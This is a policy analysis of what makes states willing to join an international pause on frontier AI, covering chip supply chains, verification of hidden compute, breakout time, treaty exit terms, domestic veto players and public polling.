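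Because model gaps are so uncertain, a rating should also account for what a country would need to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, the clearest reason to treat the race as one between two states. Computing power is also a better guide to the future than a model gap, since a follower with as much of it as the leader would close the same lag far sooner than one with less.

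Chips matter separately from data centres because a country that has chips can build a data centre for them fairly quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is due to take 12 months. A country that has already bought enough chips for a frontier training run could therefore become a competitor within a year, while one that has only announced a budget is much further away.

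Talent is the hardest part of capability to measure. The number of AI graduates is easy to find but not very informative, since few of them have trained a frontier model. A better indicator would be how many people in the country have worked on a training run at or near the frontier, and whether they could do it again without foreign colleagues or foreign chips. A country with plenty of money and chips but nobody with that experience would probably depend heavily on copying, and would slow down if the leaders stopped publishing.

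These measures place a country ahead, close behind or not competing. The label should include a date and a range, and it depends on the pause under discussion. A practical test for "close behind" is whether, if the leader paused alone, the country could overtake it before the pause ended. A follower that needs 12 months to overtake a halted leader could not do so during the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter proposed, but could during the five years of Plan A.

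## National power: what a state stands to gain, lose and enforce

National power affects a state's willingness to pause through what the state would lose if a rival won the race (stakes), whether it could make others keep to a pause (leverage), and whether it could manage without foreign AI (dependence). These factors often work against each other, so powerful states are not consistently more or less willing to pause than weak ones.

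### Stakes: how bad it would be to lose

Rivalry and military uses of AI raise the winner's advantage, W. In the race model, lowering W from 1 to 0.5 makes two equal states join a pause, however little they fear losing control of AI.

A state that loses an AI race to a friendly country might give up some export markets, while one that loses to an armed rival might no longer be able to defend itself. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give states a reason to strike first. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that by 2040 the world has sensors that military planners did not expect until much later. Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy because nobody can find them, and better sensors could make them possible to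 find.

A secure nuclear deterrent should lower W, since even a winner of the AI race with far better AI could not attack without risking its own cities. This holds only while the government trusts the deterrent to survive. A single breakthrough in sensing could undermine that trust, and a nuclear power that worries little about losing the race today could then become desperate to win it.

High stakes can also favour a long pause. In the race model, a pause is a delay, and somebody still wins afterwards. A halt lasting decades would keep existing deterrents working throughout, and a state that expects to lose the race should value that highly.

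A close alliance with the likely winner lowers W, because the winner would probably keep protecting the loser and trading with it. The trade is less dependable than the protection. In June 2026, allied governments lost access to Anthropic's best models along with everyone else.

### Leverage: who can make a pause hold

Leverage comes mostly from the supply chain for AI chips, which depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the main ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a September 2026 essay, ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year at $200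 million to $400 million each, and only Carl Zeiss of Germany can make their optics.

A few countries without a frontier laboratory could therefore slow everyone's supply of new chips, but they could do nothing about the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist.

Washington has tried to use its position in AI to control access worldwide. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips and the most capable closed models. Eighteen countries had unrestricted access, and China was in the bottom tier. The Trump administration later dropped the rule, but a government could use similar tiers to reward members of a pause and penalise outsiders.

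Leverage also includes the power to punish. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let members respond to a dangerous project with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Few countries could carry out the harsher measures, and even those few could hardly use them on each other. An American strike on Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so the United States and China have to rely on milder penalties and on the threat of resuming the race.

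A state with strong leverage may prefer to restrain others instead of itself. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in international negotiations, while keeping cooperation possible. That leverage helps bring about a pause only if Washington is prepared to trade it away. An offer to relax export controls in return for limits on both sides would be good evidence of willingness.

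### Dependence: what a customer can afford to say

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Dependence matters more as AI makes cyberattacks cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier, at about £65 per attempt. A country may soon need frontier models to defend its hospitals and power grid against attackers who have them. That danger is still mostly in the future, since basic security failings account for most successful break-ins today.

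A government that fears losing access has reason to follow its supplier's position. It risks that access if it signs a call for a pause that Washington opposes, but not if Washington supports the call. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their borders, keep open models as a fallback and pool resources with their neighbours. These steps would let a state disagree with its supplier at less risk.

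Some of these precautions would conflict with a strict pause. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so negotiators might want to stop companies from releasing strong ones. The breakout essay goes further and proposes destroying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of some systems already in use. A dependent state might support a halt to new training but object to losing the models its own services run on.

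### When the routes conflict

The routes pull the Netherlands in different directions. It belongs to NATO, so it has less to fear from an American victory than China does. ASML would give it a large part in enforcing a pause, but limits on chip production would hurt ASML, one of its most important companies. The country also relies on foreign companies for frontier models, which makes it risky to use ASML against Washington's wishes.

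Stakes probably matter most when a state or its rival could build superintelligence, and the state believes a rival that built it first could defeat it militarily. Such a state would put up with sanctions and inferior domestic chips rather than accept a pause it expected its rival to break. Leverage matters most when a state controls something that others could not replace before the pause ended. Dependence matters most when a state has no frontier project, controls no such bottleneck and gets its AI from a single supplier.

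| Route | Indicator | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The state or a close ally has nuclear forces that could survive a first strike | More willing to pause, as long as it trusts those forces |
| Stakes | Its military plans depend on having better AI than a named rival | Less willing |
| Leverage | It hosts a supplier that others could not replace during the pause | Better able to enforce a pause |
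| Leverage | It has offered to relax export controls in return for limits on both sides | More willing |
| Dependence | One foreign country supplies most of the AI that its government and essential services use | Tends to follow that country |
| Dependence | It has a written guarantee of access, or enough chips at home to run strong open models | Freer to take its own position |

### What a conditional pause has to verify

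The states with the most at stake are usually willing to pause only if their rival also holds back. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

Better detection can make up for weaker penalties. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret project in time, the penalty only has to exceed what the state would gain by cheating, but if they have one chance in ten, it has to exceed nine times that gain. Superintelligence might be worth so much that no realistic sanction could make up for poor detection.

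Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking what known chips are doing, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are achievable because inspectors could, in the worst case, switch off a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at the few relevant factories.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about a million would remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips by its large cooling equipment. One with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure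 comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government hid it.

Whether this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set a maximum for a single training run. The strictest, the draft by Scher and colleagues, sets it at 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with an initial ceiling of 10²⁵, and the other two set theirs at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden facility would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

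| Limit on a training run | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A government could therefore be fairly confident of catching violations of the loosest limit but not of the strictest. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose banning unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, since 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a cluster of about that size is far too small for a satellite to find, so enforcing the ban would depend on sales records, informants and spies.

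A loose limit also becomes less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which makes verification harder, or restrict research, which is hard to police because a few people with ordinary computers can do it.

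Inspectors must also know what the declared chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, but without much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones.

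Limits defined by capability are even harder to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that a developer might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it has. Testing the right model is also difficult, because AI abilities are improving faster than evaluators can learn to measure them.

Inspection rules can also weaken an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Blocking one would look suspicious, though, and the draft encourages both countries to keep investigating independently.

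*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that methods for policing chip exports could later help monitor an AI agreement. It adds that the methods only detect violations, which governments would still have to investigate and punish.

### What a violation gains before detection

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The breakout essay applies the idea to AI and recommends two to three years, because AI speeds up its own development and estimates could easily be wrong. Even if the true figure were one year, governments would still have time to respond.

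The essay estimates that fully automated AI research is one to two years away at the September 2026 rate of progress, so freezing AI at that level would not provide enough time. It suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. Open models would survive, and the essay estimates that they are only six to eight months behind, so destroying the closed models would extend the breakout time to roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Tighter limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the time needed, although a secret team with few chips would already be slower than today's companies.

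A longer breakout time makes the leading state safer from cheating, but it requires that state to give up capabilities it already has. The state might agree to freeze its capabilities but refuse to reduce them.

The advocates of Plan A think a state that cheated would gain little. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. They expect monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion initially, and they argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The last point is less reassuring during the planned halt, when the open projects stop advancing and even slow progress could eventually take a covert project past them.

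### How exit terms affect joining

A government is more likely to join a pause if it knows how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines this issue for a limit on training computation signed by China and the members of NATO. It assumes that the signatories cannot switch off each other's data centres and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The paper judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, whether they leave states enough sovereignty, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the risk may be just as great when that date arrives. Progress in safety research tracks the risk better, but governments may disagree about how much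 progress is enough. None of the earlier treaties the paper surveys specifies the circumstances in which the whole agreement ends.

It recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

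The four-month notice period matches the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could resume work if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. But it would also let a member leave to overtake the others, who would have only those four months to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice. A state should prefer longer notice if it worries more about its fellow members than about outsiders.

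Duration creates a similar problem. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would find a five-year halt much easier to accept. But companies would spend the last of those years preparing to race again, especially if they expected no extension.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

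Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors check that they haven't. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are keeping the same promise. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for AI. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI and an international agency certified that it met the agency's standards. Scher and colleagues go further and would let only members of their agreement own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision.

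Access is a stronger incentive for AI than it was for nuclear power. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A country that refused the terms of access would struggle to buy elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could also widen access, because exporters who could check how buyers used their chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

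The same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one, so each shipment shortens the buyer's breakout time unless monitoring is reliable. Belfield's proposal also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge numbers of chips. If better methods changed that, withholding chips would be a much weaker threat.

Assurance is harder to provide for an AI pause than for the nuclear treaty, because the treaty mainly prevents new countries from getting the bomb, whereas a pause has to stop the countries that are already ahead. Promises from a hundred states without AI laboratories would do little to reassure the United States about China. Most people consider the nuclear treaty a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a single country building superintelligence could be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear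 war, so an AI agreement would have to prevent even one such failure.

The bargain therefore suits dependent states best. Most would give up an option they could barely afford in exchange for chips they want. The United States and China would need mutual limits on what they already have, an arrangement closer to the Cold War arms control treaties.

### Does a pause freeze the existing hierarchy?

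A trailing state may see a pause as a way to keep it behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that states facing a shared danger still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects whom. Friedman expects Washington to reject Plan A because it would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

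The objection applies even more strongly to countries further behind. A country with few chips can catch up partly by finding more efficient methods, and a ban on such research would take away that option. Such a country might also have to accept decisions by a council that the leading states control.

How far a pause preserves the gap between leading and lagging AI companies depends on its design. A common limit on the size of training runs would let laggards partly catch up. Every company could train models up to the same size, but the leaders would keep the larger models they built before the limit and have more chips to run them on. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. The American and Chinese governments could therefore each see the same limit as too favourable to the other country.

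Sharing the benefits of AI could persuade a state that is behind to accept a pause, but a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence is hard to believe because nobody could force the winner to keep it. Chips, access to current models and a place on the inspection team are more convincing offers because the state receives them before the race is over. Even these are less valuable if the supplier can withdraw them at short notice.

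Staged limits would make each side's concessions smaller, so neither would have to trust the other with everything at once. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and working up to the full agreement. At each stage, a leader could release more chips or share more technology as the laggard opened more of its data centres to inspection, and the laggard could see its position improving. But the leader would still be giving up part of its lead, and if the agreement collapsed after years of shared research, more laboratories would be close to the frontier than when the agreement began.

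## Domestic institutions: who can block a pause and who can make it hold

A leader who agrees with other states to pause still has to get the pause approved at home and keep it in force. The race models leave out both steps. The leader may need the consent of a legislature, a coalition partner or the army, and may lose office before the pause ends.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders bargain with each other at one level and seek approval at home at the other, through a formal vote or the consent of a ruling party. A country's win-set is the range of agreements that would gain this approval. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

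Suppose two countries are negotiating the length of a pause. Country A's legislature would approve anything up to 18 months. Country B's ruling party would reject anything under 12 months, because it thinks a shorter pause isn't worth opening its data centres to inspectors. The leaders can agree on any length from 12 to 18 months. If an election lowers A's maximum to 10 months, they can't agree on a length, even if both leaders want a pause.

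A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's legislature would accept 13 months at most, A's leader can truthfully say so, and B has to settle for 12 or 13. This gives leaders a reason to exaggerate domestic opposition, so an observer should check such claims against actual votes.

Putnam distinguished between leaders who choose to break an agreement and leaders who cannot get one ratified, but a rival suffers either way. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, so another government might reasonably hesitate to make concessions before the Senate votes. The win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, also depends on what happens without an agreement. A serious AI accident would make continuing without one look worse and widen the win-set, while an AI-driven economic boom would narrow it.

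### Harder to adopt, harder to reverse

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a government can change policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. Adding a veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones.

Institutions that can block a pause can also make it hold. For example, limits on training could be placed on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt), with each player preferring whatever is closest to its ideal. At first there is no limit. The president's ideal is 8 and the legislature's is 3, so the legislature prefers any limit below 6 to none, and the two settle on 5.

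An election then brings in a president whose ideal is 0. A president who could decide alone would abolish the limit. If the legislature has to agree, the limit can fall only to just above 1, since the legislature likes 1 and 5 equally. If there were also an upper house whose ideal is 6, it would have accepted the original limit, because it prefers 5 to 0, but it would refuse any reduction, so the limit would stay at 5. This extra veto player protects the pause without having made it harder to adopt. An upper house with an ideal of 0 would have blocked the limit from the start.

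This protection fails if a leader can leave an agreement without asking those who approved it. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without a Senate vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018 on his own authority. A statute that forbids training beyond a set limit would be harder to undo, because repealing it takes another statute.

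An end date also weakens the protection, because any single veto player can block an extension. A country with many veto players might therefore keep an indefinite pause for decades but fail to renew a five-year one.

### Regime type and credible promises

A government with few internal checks can stop its companies quickly, but it may not want to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before release. The final version dropped the general licensing requirement, apparently to help the industry grow, but kept the security assessments and content controls.

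Democracies can also act fast when the executive has the right powers, as the US government did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The powers a government has over AI companies may therefore matter more than whether it is a democracy.

Making a promise that others believe is a separate problem. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who back down from public commitments suffer politically at home, and that democratic leaders probably suffer more. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks replied that many autocrats suffer too, provided that colleagues can remove them and foreigners can see that this is possible. Both were writing about threats in a crisis. The argument is weaker for a pause, because a leader who broke an unpopular one might gain votes.

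Open political systems are easier for outsiders to check. As Abiri notes, scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and revised rules, while American policy leaves a record of hearings and public comments. Journalists, whistleblowers and court cases can also expose a secret project. A closed state may have to accept more intrusive inspections to provide the same assurance. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 convention banning them. Open states can sometimes hide large projects too, as the United States did when it kept the Manhattan Project secret from nearly all its legislators.

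Open political systems also change policy with elections. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in 2025. A rival considering a pause with the United States would have to ask whether the next president would keep to it. With China, the bigger worry would be AI development hidden from inspectors.

### How industry shapes a government's position

Companies are rarely formal veto players, but they affect what veto players want. They can do this without lobbying, because politicians care about growth, jobs and share prices. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

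Those costs are larger where AI is a bigger part of the economy. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, according to figures Abiri cites. That was about 0.4% of American GDP and 0.05% of Chinese GDP. The comparison leaves out state funding, so it understates China's stake.

Companies also argue that restrictions at home would help foreign rivals. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that state AI laws might undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in 2018 already included the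 argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri shows that companies and officials made the same argument, but not that the companies persuaded the officials, who may have believed it already.

The article then tests three assumptions behind the argument: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that being first makes a country safer. On the first, a popular ranking based on users' votes shows the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one falling from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri attributes the narrower lead to falling costs, open research and researchers moving between employers and countries.

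That evidence is weaker than it looks. On one standard test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but the best models were nearing the maximum score, which would have narrowed the gap anyway. The gap can still be large on harder tests, as the British and American institutes found for cyberattack skills in July 2026.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mainly from environmental regulation, where a review of the research found that rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, especially if a few months' delay matters. On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a deregulated race would spread dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, to rivals and criminals within months.

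For the opposing view, Abiri cites Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who consider it critical that the main breakthroughs happen in the United States and want policies that preserve its lead. They disagree largely about how much a short lead is worth. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. If AI is about to automate AI research, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, which makes the argument for racing much stronger.

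Abiri's case is also stronger for safety rules than for a pause. Well-designed rules might hardly slow developers, whereas a pause is meant to slow them. And if rivals catch up within months, a country that pauses alone soon loses its lead, so the evidence against deregulation is also a reason to insist that rivals pause too.

Events in 2026 showed that a government may oppose a slowdown on competitive grounds even when leading companies want one. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. When he called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). However, the companies had not asked for anything that would make them lose their lead, and chipmakers and investors had their own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

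### Agencies, courts and local governments

Security agencies can push a government toward a pause or against one. They may know more than anyone else about a rival's progress and about AI-assisted attacks, but they also want the best AI for themselves. Their judgement may also depend on cooperation from AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed partnerships with the government to test powerful models and share secret intelligence on threats.

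Safety institutes have less power, because governments set them up to test models and most cannot order a company to stop training one. Their influence comes from evidence, which can change ministers' estimates of the risk of losing control. A rival government might doubt that evidence unless its own experts could repeat the tests.

Courts can enforce a halt or suspend one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic importance. An agency that relied on an old, general law to stop a training run would probably be challenged on that ground. Even if the government eventually won, a court order suspending the halt early in the case could let the company finish the run.

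In a federation, states and provinces can act when the national government doesn't. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, recommends more disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. These laws make developers more transparent without limiting their speed, which puts them at step 1 of the scale. They could still help a later pause, because whistleblowers and accident reports would give other countries evidence that the United States was complying.

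National governments can take away their states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

Local governments can also refuse permission for data centres, which slows AI development without regulating models. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC* that data centres were a prominent issue in several races before the November 2026 elections.

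### What the public wants

The most direct international comparison is a poll that Public First, a British research firm, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It questioned more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% said AI had advanced far enough and favoured holding it back to reduce the risks, while 30.6% to 39.8% wanted developers to continue building more powerful models. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Молотов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the first group's choice as a pause, while Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, in Russian, describes it as a slowdown.

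Support for regulation is broader and varies more between countries. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that in spring 2024, majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. It also reports that demand for strict rules on workplace AI depended heavily on what happened to jobs.

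Many people have no settled view of AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) discusses a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Such opinions could shift quickly after an accident or a run of good news.

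People can like AI and still want limits on it. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But in another 37-country survey, people were pessimistic about its effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

In the United States, 64% of people think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, take this figure from the Institute's polling. The Institute campaigns for that policy, but they add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure. In 2023, about 60% of Americans backed the Institute's call for a six-month pause, so support for restraint began well before the incidents of 2026.

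### How wording changes the numbers

Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026 that asked about the pace of AI.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
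| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

Quinnipiac and CBS offered nearly the same choices in polls within two weeks of each other, but the total for stopping or slowing AI development was 77% in Quinnipiac's poll and 55% in CBS's. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for stopping and implied that development would resume. This wording may not explain the whole gap, because the pollsters also recruit people differently. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which fits the CBS figures better than Quinnipiac's.

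In one survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, voters' support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems depended on the alternative. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data centre also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one without AI-specific rules.

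In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled, compared with 64% for a similar idea in the Future of Life Institute's polling. The 82% figure probably overstates support, because people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't given an alternative.

### Does opinion predict policy?

Public opinion in the six countries in the Public First poll differs by less than six percentage points, so any large differences between their governments' positions on a pause must come mostly from something else. A proper statistical test would need many more countries and the same question asked in each.

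In the United States, policy on the pace of AI is at odds with majority opinion. In all five polls, a majority thought AI was moving too fast or wanted it slowed or stopped, but the administration rejected a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. Trump justified rejecting a slowdown by the need to stay ahead of China, but slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

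Trump's supporters are more divided. CBS found that 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, against 68% of Democrats. Among Trump voters in the Public First poll, 44% favoured a slowdown and 40% thought the United States should keep up with other countries even if that meant extra risk. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the country to lead in AI. A president who listens mainly to his own party has less reason to slow down than the national figures suggest.

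Voters who want a slowdown also have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In September, Wilkins argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (2026) that neither party was willing to exploit the public's mistrust of AI laboratories. Democrats had begun to attack Trump's resistance to regulation, which is easier than promising a pause.

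Concern about AI does not always lead to support for restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military uses of AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of those uses. They may have wanted protection from other countries' AI. If so, more fear could strengthen demands to race.

Safety standards fit public opinion better than a pause does. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and several states have passed transparency laws. Politicians can pass such laws without stopping anyone's work, so public support may be strong enough to get standards adopted but too weak to bring about a pause.

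### What to measure

| Indicator | How to measure it | Effect on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Veto players | Count whose agreement the government needs to join, extend and leave a pause | Many at entry make adoption harder, and many at exit make reversal harder |
| AI's share of investment | Spending on AI companies and data centres as a share of all investment in the country | A higher share makes a halt more costly for politicians |
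| Legal power to halt a training run | Find the law, the official who can use it and how long an order lasts | Clear powers make a pause quicker to start and harder to challenge in court |
| How much voters care | The share who name AI as a top issue without prompting, and whether a major party campaigns on it | Strong concern helps only if voters want restraint more than they want to win the race |

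A government that can restrict access to AI models may still lack the legal power to stop their training. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and American export rules can cut off foreign users. Neither power necessarily stops a company from training a stronger model for its own use.

Polls that ask people to pick from a list may exaggerate how much they care about an issue. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Many of them might still choose a candidate based on food prices. A better sign of how much voters care is whether a candidate who promises to limit AI gains votes from people who would otherwise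 support another party.

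## Historical experience: what earlier technologies taught each country

Two governments can read the same forecast about AI and reach different conclusions because earlier technologies turned out differently for them. People who remember a disaster may expect the next technology to go wrong too, which raises C, the perceived cost of losing control of AI. Officials also remember which rivals kept their promises. In the race model, two worried states may each be willing to pause only if they expect the other to, so if one believes the other broke a promise decades ago, both could keep racing.

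Old controversies also leave behind regulators, laws and protest groups, which can help a country respond quickly when a new danger appears. A country's stories about progress can affect the value its people give to W, the winner's advantage. If schoolchildren learn that foreigners conquered their country because it had fallen behind in technology, they will probably give W a high value as adults.

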